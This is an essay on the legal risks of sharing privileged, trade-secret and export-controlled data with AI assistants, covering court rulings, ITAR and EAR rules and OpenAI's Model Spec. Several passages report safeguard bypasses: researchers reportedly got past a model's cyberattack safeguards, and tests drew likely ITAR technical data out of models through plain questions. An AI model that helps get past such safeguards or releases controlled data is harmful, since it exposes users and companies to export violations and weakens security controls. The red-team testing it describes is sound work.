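Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defenses after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected the documents. Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*.

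Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the attorney-client privilege. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that users accepted, Anthropic collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a harder question, because he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But the lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

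The part most relevant to companies is a footnote, which states that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A manager at the blade supplier would take the same risk by pasting in a lawyer's letter about a dispute with the engine manufacturer to get a plain-English summary.

Other judges have been more willing to protect AI-generated material as work product. On the day that Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled for a plaintiff who had no lawyer and had prepared her case with AI. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his reason that such programs "are tools, not persons". Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* explains that a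 litigant waives this protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and typing it into ChatGPT does not do either.

Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) took a similar view in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment case in which the plaintiff was also representing himself. The judge wrote that AI companies do collect user data, but that this does not "eliminate all expectations of privacy". Google stores millions of people's emails, and few people would say that every Gmail user has given up confidentiality.

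These decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Michigan and Colorado plaintiffs represented themselves in civil cases, whereas Heppner had lawyers but used Claude without their direction. An analysis in the National Law Review argues that Heppner lost because of consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either fact would change the legal analysis. Better privacy terms alone may not be enough, though, since Rakoff thought it decisive that Claude is not a lawyer.

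None of this determines whether a furnace schedule is still a trade secret. Privilege limits what a court or prosecutor can make people hand over, and sharing a privileged letter with an outsider usually ends it. A trade secret need not involve a lawyer, and its owner can share it with any number of employees, suppliers and consultants who have agreed to keep it confidential. Trade secret status does not entitle the owner to refuse a court order. A judge who needs to see the schedule will normally order the supplier to produce it and restrict who may read it.

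*Heppner*'s reading of the privacy policy does apply here. If consumer terms leave a user with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, it is hard to argue that the same terms impose a duty of confidence on the provider.

### Whether an enterprise contract is a reasonable measure

Business customers can usually get better terms, including a promise not to train on their data. IPWatchdog calls it an open question whether a court would accept such a contract as a reasonable measure to keep the information secret, and gives arguments on both sides.

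The argument in favor is that the Monsanto rule is about recipients with no obligation of confidentiality, and a provider that has signed a confidentiality clause has one. IPWatchdog compares this to a nondisclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted, and adds that independent auditors check the security of enterprise services. It would also be strange if the supplier kept its secret by storing the schedule with a cloud host but lost it by sending the same file to an AI provider on the same terms.

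The Colorado case offers something close to a checklist. Having protected the plaintiff's own notes, Dominguez Braswell restricted what either side could do with the other's confidential information, which could include trade secrets. Nobody may put it into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

- The provider may not store or use the inputs to train or improve its model.
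- It may not disclose them to anyone else, except where this is essential to running the service, and then only to companies with equally strict obligations.
- It must let the user delete everything on request.

The user must also document these protections in writing. The judge recognized that the order would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. The order regulates evidence in a lawsuit and doesn't decide what counts as a trade secret. But a supplier whose provider had accepted these terms could at least show that a federal judge thought them adequate for another party's secrets.

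However, courts look at everything the owner did to protect the secret, and a contract with the provider is only part of that. IPWatchdog expects judges to ask which employees could use the system, whether a policy told them what they could enter, and whether anyone had trained them. The contract does not stop a colleague from asking the assistant for any file on the shared drive, nor does it cover employees' personal accounts. An opponent would also point out that even strict contracts tend to let the provider keep some material to monitor abuse.

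The argument in favor looks stronger. Most of the objections show only that a contract is not enough by itself, which is also true of a nondisclosure agreement with a machine shop. A supplier that has an enterprise contract, limits access and gives staff a page of clear rules would probably satisfy a court, but one that buys the licenses and gives staff no guidance might not. Running a model in-house avoids much of the argument because the information never leaves the company, but many small suppliers could not afford it.

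### Uploads the employer never approved

Trinidad uploaded her own material, but at most companies the person uploading is an employee who does not own the secret and may be breaking the rules. It isn't obvious that the employer should lose trade secret protection as a result.

Sharma, writing about Indian law, argues that a trade secret loses its secrecy once it is given to an AI service. India has no trade-secrets statute, and although a judge there can order a person not to disclose something, the order cannot restore secrecy to information that a model has already absorbed, and there is no human recipient to restrain. An American version of this argument would start from the Monsanto rule, under which disclosing a trade secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential ends its protection. If the AI company has made no promise of confidentiality, it makes no practical difference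 to that company who submitted the information. IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms may also commit their employer to having its data used for training.

But the Monsanto rule describes owners who disclose their own secrets. An employee who ignores company policy has no authority to consent for the owner. The Act also requires only reasonable measures, which can sometimes fail. It lists breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper means of getting a secret, which would make little sense if every such breach ended the protection, because an owner could then hardly ever sue over one. A schedule in a provider's logs is also not generally known to other blade makers. Sharma's argument is strongest where the provider has trained on the material and the model can repeat it, but an upload alone does not establish either.

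The secret probably survives if the employer had real precautions in place and acts quickly when it finds out. It would not survive if the schedule became common knowledge among rivals. An employer probably can't rely on rules that exist only on paper. The many employers that have never clearly told staff what they may share with AI tools would have trouble persuading a judge that they had taken reasonable measures.

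A Connecticut lawsuit might have tested some of this. It involved Otter, an AI service that joins meetings, records them and writes transcripts. The National Law Review's *Mind Your Audience* (2024) reports that West Technology Group and a related company fired a salesman, Karl Sundstrom, and discovered he had been using Otter when it tried to join a sales call under his name four days later. They complained that he still had access to recordings of confidential meetings. Keller's *Salesman Used AI To Transcribe Calls, Steal Secrets, Cos. Say* (2024) reports that they also accused him of forwarding more than 200 confidential messages to his personal email and taking secrets about accounts worth $12 million.

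The companies' position depended on the information still being secret after it had gone to Otter, which they called an unauthorized program. No court ruled on whether it was still secret. Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024) records that a judge ordered Sundstrom in February 2024 to return any company documents he still had, and that the two sides settled in November.

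A Beijing court looked more closely at what an employer must tell its staff, in a dismissal dispute. 王 (2026) reports the case in *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了*, on the website of China's national radio. Ms. Wu worked in compliance at an insurance company and had signed several confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 she uploaded a spreadsheet of audit problems to an outside AI platform for help with data analysis and slides. A month later the company fired her for a serious breach of its information security rules.

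The Chaoyang District court found the dismissal unlawful. The rules the company relied on applied to deliberate leaks, and Wu had only wanted to work faster, with tools her managers had recommended. The company had not banned outside AI tools or trained its staff to use them. It also failed to prove that the spreadsheet was confidential or that the upload had caused any loss. The court ordered the company to keep employing her and pay her more than 46,000 yuan, and the company lost its appeal.

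Although the court ruled for Wu, it urged employees to be careful with anything marked confidential. One of the judges, Chai Xu, said that companies should grade their documents by secrecy and tell staff plainly what they must never upload. An American employer in the same position might keep its right to sue and still lose, because a defendant would cite the same lack of policy and training that helped Wu keep her job as evidence that the company had taken no reasonable measures.

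### Duties to a client

The supplier has fewer defenses if it shares the engine manufacturer's drawing. A nondisclosure agreement usually covers anything the client provides in confidence, even if it isn't a trade secret. Sending the drawing to an AI provider would break that agreement, and the client would not have to prove that anyone misused the drawing, though it may not recover much money without a loss. The client might also sue for misappropriation, because the supplier learned the dimensions under a duty to limit their use.

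An enterprise contract between the supplier and the AI provider may well keep the drawing secret, but it does not solve the problem, because the engine manufacturer has not agreed to it. The manufacturer also has its own secret to protect. Nondisclosure agreements with suppliers are one of the reasonable measures it takes to do so, and it can't let suppliers ignore them.

Many agreements don't mention AI because they were written before the tools existed. That probably doesn't help the supplier much. In the Colorado case, the existing court order banned disclosure in any fashion, apart from listed exceptions. Dominguez Braswell noted that sending confidential information to an AI provider that stores it for its own purposes might already violate that order, before any amendment about AI. A judge could easily read a broad nondisclosure agreement the same way.

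Some courts have gone further. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* describes *Jeffries*, in which the court barred the parties from uploading any of the other side's documents to public AI tools, confidential or not. The court was worried that nobody could retrieve the data after training or, without a contract, be sure where it would go. An engine manufacturer could reasonably have the same worries about its drawings. It could also copy the Colorado conditions into its next supplier agreement to avoid disputes over what the old wording meant.

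Professional codes also impose a personal duty. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without prior consent unless the law or the code allows it. The society's ethics board applied this rule to an environmental engineer who put a client's data into an "open-source" AI program to help write a report. The board treated the upload as equivalent to placing the client's private information in the public domain, and nothing suggested that the client had agreed to it.

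The conclusion about consent is sound, but the comparison with the public domain is too broad. An open-source model running on the engineer's own computer sends the data to nobody, while a closed commercial chatbot sends it to another company, so whether a model is open-source is a poor guide to the risk. The code also has limited reach in industry, where many American engineers have no professional license and do not belong to the society. Their duty of confidentiality comes mostly from the contract with the client and their employment agreement.

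Lawyers have more detailed guidance. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a "self-learning" tool, one that may reuse what it receives in later answers. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. The opinion is advisory, but it covers a problem the engineering case leaves out. A tool that learns from one client's file could reveal its contents to other lawyers in the same firm who should not see them. The blade supplier has the same problem if it works for two competing engine manufacturers, and keeping the assistant in-house would not fix it.

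### Secrets that AI can work out

AI could also weaken trade secrets that nobody has uploaded. The American definition excludes information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, which traditionally meant looking it up in patents, trade journals or reference books. If a model can combine such sources to produce the supplier's furnace schedule, a rival might argue that the schedule was never a trade secret.

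No reported decision had addressed this argument when IPWatchdog discussed it in spring 2026. According to the article, courts will probably treat what AI finds in public sources like any other public information. Some commentators predict that most trade secrets will lose protection as the models improve. Others might welcome that, because information anyone can get from a chatbot arguably does not deserve protection, and the change would only raise the standard for what does.

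Independent derivation is different from ready ascertainability. A rival that uses AI to work out the schedule from published metallurgy, without help from a leak, has done nothing wrong even if the schedule is still a trade secret, and the supplier can still sue anyone who stole it. But if the schedule is readily ascertainable, it is not a trade secret, so even someone who stole it is not liable for misappropriating one. Defendants who did not derive the schedule independently therefore gain the most from arguing that it is readily ascertainable.

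The word "readily" should limit their success. A model might suggest a dozen plausible schedules for the alloy, but somebody would still have to find out which one keeps the blades straight. If that takes months of furnace trials, it is hard to call the answer readily ascertainable. This protection will shrink if simulations become good enough to replace the trials. Secrets that cleverly combine known steps seem more exposed than those that depend on a company's own measurements.

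Courts will also have to watch for hindsight, because an expert who has already seen the schedule can steer a model towards it with well-chosen questions. A fair test would use prompts written by somebody who has not seen the schedule and sources that were public when the defendant took it. The model must also not have learned the schedule from a leak, such as an employee's stray upload, because its answer would then not be evidence of what the public sources contain.

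## Export-controlled technical data

The engine manufacturer can let its supplier upload the drawing of the civil blade to an AI service. It can't give that permission for the military variant, because only the US government can lift the export restriction on that drawing. The government can fine the supplier for an export even if nobody there knew it was one.

### The two American regimes

The State Department controls the military items on the US Munitions List through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other sensitive goods and know-how through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover "dual-use" items, meaning civil products that also have military uses, and some less sensitive military items.

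ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". *Technical data*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines this mainly as information required to design, make, test, operate, repair or modify a military item, including drawings and photographs. The definition excludes engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. So an assistant can explain to anyone why turbine blades slowly stretch when hot, but the exclusion doesn't cover the dimensions of a particular military blade.

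The EAR's term for technical data is "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the rules to nearly everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world, unless another agency controls them or an exclusion applies. Many items subject to the EAR need no license. Whether one is required depends on the item, destination, recipient and use.

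To classify an item, a company checks the Munitions List first and turns to Commerce's list only if the item isn't there. Under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the buyer's intended use does not by itself decide the classification, so a military blade stays on the list even if the buyer wants it for a museum. A company that is unsure can ask the department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

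The civil blade may also be controlled. Entry 9E003 on Commerce's list covers certain gas turbine engine technology. Foreign technology that contains only a little controlled American technology is usually not subject to the EAR, but several parts of this entry have no such allowance. If a foreign firm consults the American data to make its own drawing, that drawing can be subject to US controls. The same would presumably be true if an assistant did the redrawing.

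### Who counts as a foreign recipient

Sending controlled data out of the United States by any method is an export. Boston College's compliance guide *Key Definitions* counts video calls and cloud downloads among those methods. Releasing the data to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. ITAR's definition of a release in the Code of Federal Regulations includes spoken exchanges, so a conversation on a factory floor can be enough. Lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, whatever their citizenship.

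The EAR and ITAR count nationality differently. Suppose one of the supplier's engineers, in the United States on a work visa, is an Indian citizen who later became a British citizen as well. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* covers a nearly identical case. Under the EAR, the most recent citizenship governs, so a release to the engineer is an export to the United Kingdom. Under ITAR, it is also an export to India.

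| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department | Commerce Department (BIS) |
| Items covered | US Munitions List | Dual-use items and some military ones |
| Controlled information | "Technical data" | "Technology" |
| Nationality that counts | Every citizenship, past or present, and any current permanent residency | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| Public information | Outside the controls if it reached the public through listed channels | Outside the controls if available without restrictions on passing it on |

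### Public information

Both ITAR and the EAR exclude information that is already public, but ITAR's test is stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* lists the channels that count under ITAR, including bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences. Under the EAR, eCFR's *Published* also excludes anything on a website open to the public, with some exceptions. For example, files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun frame stay controlled even after someone posts them.

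A trade secret will hardly ever qualify for the exclusion for public information, because information that meets its requirements is no longer secret. A company also cannot avoid the rules by publishing controlled data itself. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that an improper disclosure may be a violation.

### Liability without fault

Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the maximum civil fine at roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the EAR and over $1.2 million under ITAR. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over violations that included unauthorized transfers of defense technical data to foreign persons.

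Export-controlled data therefore exposes the supplier to a different risk than a trade secret does. If an engineer uploads the furnace schedule by mistake and the provider deletes it the next day, the supplier has probably lost nothing. If the engineer uploads military data and a foreign employee of the provider opens the file, a violation has occurred, and deleting the file doesn't undo it.

### Europe and Britain

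European and British controls also rely on lists of military and dual-use items, with extra rules for unlisted items that might be put to dangerous use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that AI models, algorithms and training data may fall under such controls. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* describes a similar position in British law. An exporter may need a license because of what an AI system can do, or because the exporter knows or suspects that somebody could use the system's answers in a program for weapons of mass destruction.

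The most important difference in an office is that EU and UK rules generally depend on where the data go, while US rules also depend on who reads them. A British supplier could usually show a British military drawing to an Indian colleague at the next desk without exporting it, but uploading it to a server in Virginia would be an export. If the drawing came from the United States, US rules would still apply to it in Britain.

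### Uploading controlled data

Under both regimes, sending data to a US person within the United States is not an export. If the provider is an American company with servers in the United States, the upload itself may not break any export rule.

What happens next is harder to know. Foreign employees might debug the service or review conversations that a filter has flagged for abuse, and the provider might use contractors abroad or send work to a data center in Ireland when American ones are busy. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that foreign nationals are a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. If a foreign employee opens the military drawing, that is a deemed export, and sending the drawing to Ireland in readable form is an ordinary export.

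Under the EAR, a foreign administrator who could open a file but never does has not received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay about one of Anthropic's models, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. This is of limited help to the supplier, who has no way to find out whether anyone opened the file. Zero data retention doesn't settle the matter either, because it limits what the provider stores afterwards, not who can see the file, or in which country, while the model is processing it.

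Training a model on the drawing would prolong the problem. Friling Law argues that training data reflecting the specifications of Munitions List systems may be technical data, and that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may be too. Even a supplier that trains its own model in-house on its military work may therefore have to keep some of its foreign engineers away from the model as well as the drawings.

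### Whether encryption solves the problem

Both regimes exempt properly encrypted data. The State Department created its exemption in a rule in the Federal Register (2019), so that companies could store technical data on foreign infrastructure, or send it that way, without exporting it. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, it applies when all of these are true:

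- The data are unclassified, and the encryption meets a federal standard or is comparably strong.
- The data stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt them.
- The recipient is the sender, a US person in the United States, or somebody with authorization to receive them.
- Nobody sends the data from a prohibited country such as China, or intentionally sends or stores them there.

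The Commerce version from BIS is very similar, though it doesn't restate who the recipient may be.

This works well for storage. The supplier encrypts the military drawing, keeps the key, and leaves the file on a server in almost any country. The hosting company cannot read the drawing, and under both rules its ability to access the encrypted file does not count as a release.

In an ordinary AI service, the provider's servers have to decrypt the drawing before the model can process it. The padlock in a browser only means that the file is encrypted on its way to those servers. The supplier could say that the provider is the intended recipient. If the provider is a US person in the United States, the exemption then covers the transmission, even if it passes through foreign cables. Once the file arrives, the exemption ends and the usual rules about foreign staff and foreign servers apply.

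The supplier also can't claim to be both sender and recipient on the grounds that it gets the answer back, because the provider would then be a third party that can decrypt the drawing. Decrypting it on a server abroad is also a problem because ITAR's definition of a release includes using a key or password to decrypt technical data that is outside the United States. This apparently applies whether or not anyone reads the result.

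Some services can run a model in a sealed part of the processor that the provider's staff cannot inspect. This makes a foreign employee less likely to see the drawing, but the drawing is still in readable form during processing, which the definition of end-to-end encryption doesn't seem to allow. A company might argue that the sealed part lies within its "in-country security boundary", a phrase in the definition, but relying on that argument without first asking the government would be rash.

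### Restricted cloud services

A company that wants to use AI on controlled data can run a model on its own machines or rent a restricted cloud service. Amazon's AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government are separate from the companies' ordinary services, keep data in the United States and limit administrative access to US persons. Both offer some commercial AI models. These services avoid the encryption problem because the model reads the data in a place where no foreign person should have access to it.

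Providers also advertise approval under FedRAMP, the federal program for vetting the security of cloud services. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that ChatGPT Enterprise is available at FedRAMP's Moderate level and recommends it for a pilot program on export license information at BIS. But FedRAMP approval concerns security and does not by itself guarantee that only US persons can see the data. The supplier needs a written commitment about the nationality of staff and the location of servers, and it should ask specifically about technical support and subcontractors.

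A restricted service also doesn't control what the supplier's own foreign employees can access. Defense contractors and research universities handle this with a technology control plan, which includes staff screening, access limits and logs, training, and audits. The Just Security article recommends such plans to AI developers for their internal models. The supplier's plan would also have to cover the assistant, so that it can retrieve only the files the user is allowed to open.

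### Controlled data that nobody uploaded

A model can also produce controlled information on its own. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers on several categories of the Munitions List. The researchers worked with an ITAR expert who used to analyze commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department. They asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category.

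The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it is a fairly limited one. "At least one category" leaves open how often the models failed, and the researchers did not check the information by making anything from it. "Likely" is the judgment of the researchers and their expert, not a ruling by the State Department. They sensibly kept the categories secret, because naming them would help people get around the controls, but this makes the result hard for outsiders to check. Still, a determined user would probably get more information than plain questions did, and newer models would probably know more.

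The exclusions for public information may not solve the problem, even though developers train models largely on public text. The article gives several reasons, the best of which is that a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published. Another is that some material on the internet never passed through one of ITAR's listed channels.

The article also argues that an answer to one user is not a publication. This refutes the claim that everything a public chatbot produces is public, but a paragraph from a library book shouldn't become controlled data just because a model repeated it.

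### Whether the provider is the exporter

If a user in China gets controlled data from an American model, somebody has presumably exported it, and the Just Security article argues that it was the provider. The user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. The EAR define the exporter by its authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item, and the provider decides who gets an account and which safeguards the model has. Because civil liability is strict, a provider would not automatically escape it by showing that the user had tricked the model. The article applies this argument only to models that the developer runs itself, and leaves aside those that anyone can download.

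This puts providers in what the article calls a trilemma:

- They can't reliably work out, for each answer, whether it contains controlled data and whether this user may have it.
- They can't block every subject that the regulations touch, because that would cripple the models for ordinary research and engineering.
- They can't ignore the issue without risking violations.

The second point allows a middle course, such as blocking a few of the most dangerous subjects and accepting some leakage elsewhere. The article recommends roughly this as government policy. It isn't safe for providers today, because a sensible compromise is no defense under strict liability.

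The argument is plausible but has weak spots. The definition of an exporter assumes a person who decides to send a particular item, whereas a provider has only decided to offer a service that might produce one. It is also debatable whether incorrect information was "required" to make anything. And the United States would gain little from restricting American models if foreign ones give the same answers, as the article acknowledges.

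The argument is also weaker for a business customer's own data. A supplier that gives a foreign engineer an account and connects the assistant to a drive of military drawings has chosen both the recipient and the data. The supplier therefore looks much more like the exporter than the provider does, just as it would if it had emailed the drawings.

Other critics dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. That became a practical question in June 2026.

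### The June 2026 letter

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export or transfer two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users on short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

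The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' cyberattack abilities. How serious the bypass was is still disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as making a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

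The Commerce Department often sends companies "is informed" letters, which impose a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The letter's stated legal basis included a provision about military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, but it applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian spy.

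The letter also treated remote use of a model as a release of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, BIS had concluded that using cloud software remotely was not an export as long as no code or technology was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of advanced models, which someone could use to run a copy, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

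The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong case against Commerce's position. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make model access one. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

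None of this much weakens the claim that an individual answer can be an export. The essay accepts that each output is "obviously released to a user". If the answer contains the dimensions of a military blade, a foreign user who reads it has received those dimensions, whether or not they have received the model. A court could reject the letter's theory and still hold somebody responsible for the answer.

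Commerce loosened the controls within weeks. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with tighter safeguards, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

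Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Lifting the controls also did not settle whether remote access is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the end of the controls may have left the court little to decide. Commerce still has the statute and regulations it relied on. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the government's "voluntary" reviews of new models are now that companies have seen the alternative. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

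### The military variant of the blade

The note about the military variant on the supplier's process sheet may be only a few lines long, but it could be what someone needs to turn the civil blade into the military one. The supplier should first ask the engine manufacturer how it has classified the variant. If neither knows, the State Department can rule on it, and until then it is safest to treat the note as ITAR technical data.

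Deleting the note before uploading the sheet helps but may not be enough. The two variants may share most of their dimensions, and Commerce may control the civil variant's dimensions anyway. Less obviously, if the supplier hardens both blades with the same furnace schedule, that schedule may be information required to produce a military item. The supplier would still own it as a trade secret but could no longer share it freely.

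Suppose the sheet is ITAR technical data. An American engineer exports nothing by opening it with an assistant on the supplier's own machines, where only US persons on the project have access. A restricted cloud service should also satisfy the export rules, though the supplier would still need the engine manufacturer's consent under the nondisclosure agreement. With an ordinary business chatbot, the engineer can't tell whether the upload will lead to an export, and a promise not to train on the data doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

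The in-house assistant can still cause a violation. If the engineer with Indian and British citizenship asks why the blades are bending, the assistant may find the process sheet on the shared drive and answer with the holding temperature for the military variant. The supplier would then have made a deemed export to both countries, even though nothing left the building and the engineer may not have known the temperature was export-controlled. If the assistant also includes the temperature in a web search, it sends controlled data to a search company whose staff and servers could be anywhere.

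### What an assistant cannot check

The assistant lacks most of the facts that decide whether a transfer is lawful:

- **Nationality.** A user can type anything. Employers find the question awkward too: the BIS FAQs include one from an employer who believed that equal employment rules forbade asking staff about citizenship.
- **Location.** An internet address suggests a country, but it is easy to disguise. The assistant may also not know which country its own servers are in.
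- **Classification.** This can take an expert hours, and it depends on details that a drawing may not show, such as which engine the part was designed for.

Models can help with classification but can't settle it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few sample items and a tool for looking up the regulations. The model combined rules from different parts of the EAR and recognized an Nvidia circuit board from a picture alone, but it sometimes relied on hints in the question. The institute considers the results promising but wants more realistic tests. It regards any error as unacceptable, so a human would have to review the answers of a model that makes mistakes, which takes as much effort as classifying the items from scratch. The institute therefore concludes that a model is useful only if it is at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. That standard may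 be too strict for a small supplier with no export specialist, which would at least learn which entries to ask a lawyer about.

An assistant can also rely on facts the deployer has already checked. The supplier knows which employees may see military data and can give the assistant that list or, better, block its access to the files when anyone else is asking. The assistant can then decline to share the holding temperature without guessing anyone's nationality, and can still discuss the general causes of distortion in heat treatment, which any metallurgy course covers.

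Without such a list, the assistant can look for signs such as an ITAR marking, a military engine's name or a defense contract number, and ask about them before sending anything to another person or tool. It should not treat the user's assurance as proof, though it should give more weight to an assurance from a verified company account than to one from an anonymous user. How much it should then help depends on more than export law.

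When an engineer uploads a drawing marked as export-controlled to an ordinary AI service, the provider has the file before the model reads the marking, so a warning can't prevent the upload. A filter on the company's own network would have been more useful. The assistant can still avoid repeating the contents or passing them to other tools, and it can tell the engineer to contact whoever handles the company's export compliance the same day. Both agencies accept voluntary disclosures of violations and may reduce the penalties for companies that make them.

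## When an assistant should help, warn or refuse

Once the supplier's engineer has uploaded the blade drawing and asked why the parts are bending, a refusal can only deprive the engineer of an answer. Refusing is sometimes still right because the answer itself would do harm, but more often the engineer is entitled to it.

### OpenAI's rules on supplied content

OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. In the version of October 27, 2025, four rules matter most for confidential files:

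- The model should assume that users have the rights to the content they supply. OpenAI's usage policies already forbid customers to violate other people's rights, so the model need not ask for proof.
- It may transform that content, for example by translating or summarizing it, even where it would not produce the same material from scratch. The reasoning is that the user already has it. The permission doesn't extend to adding harmful information or making the material much easier to act on.
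- It should assume best intentions, and so read an ambiguous request the way a reasonable person would probably mean it.
- It should refuse once the user shows an illicit intent, even if it would otherwise do the task.

Under these rules, if the engineer asks for an English translation of a German heat-treatment specification, the model translates it without asking where it came from. But the model should decline if the engineer adds that a friend copied the specification from a competitor's server.

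OpenAI's early rules on rights focused on published works. The first Model Spec's examples for respecting creators were song lyrics and a paywalled article, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Disclosure harms trade secrets differently. One more person reading a song's lyrics does almost no harm, but a leaked furnace schedule can do most of its damage through a single reader at a competitor. Copyright also protects an author's expression rather than the facts, so a summary of a published work is often harmless, while a summary of a furnace schedule could reveal the whole secret.

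The Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text inside an uploaded file has no authority, so the model does not have to obey a "do not copy" notice on the customer's drawing. The notice is still good evidence that the drawing belongs to somebody else, and the model should take it into account.

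The ranking also lets a deployer narrow the presumption of rights. The blade supplier could tell its assistant to decline questions about one customer's drawings unless they come from that customer's team. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude to add restrictions like this, but they can't remove its most basic prohibitions.

### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the older version in philosophy and practice, with essentially the same ranking of instructions.

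That verdict covers the document as a whole, so the wording of any of the four rules may have changed. Mowshowitz also found many line edits, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision in August. Anyone drafting a company policy should work from the current wording.

The highest level of the Spec now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws and less on preventing physical harm. Those laws include trade secret law and export controls, so the change could support more refusals. It probably won't make much difference, because the 2025 text already listed violations of law among the things its strictest rules should prevent.

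The new text's discussion of good intentions covers in more detail what users would want if they thought about it. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. An engineer about to put a client's drawing into a personal account is in a similar position, except that the client may be the one who regrets it.

Under the new version, the model also must not get around a restriction by delegating. For example, an agent that declines to convert a stolen drawing must not hand the job to another agent. Harmful instructions from users and developers remain one of the main categories of risk.

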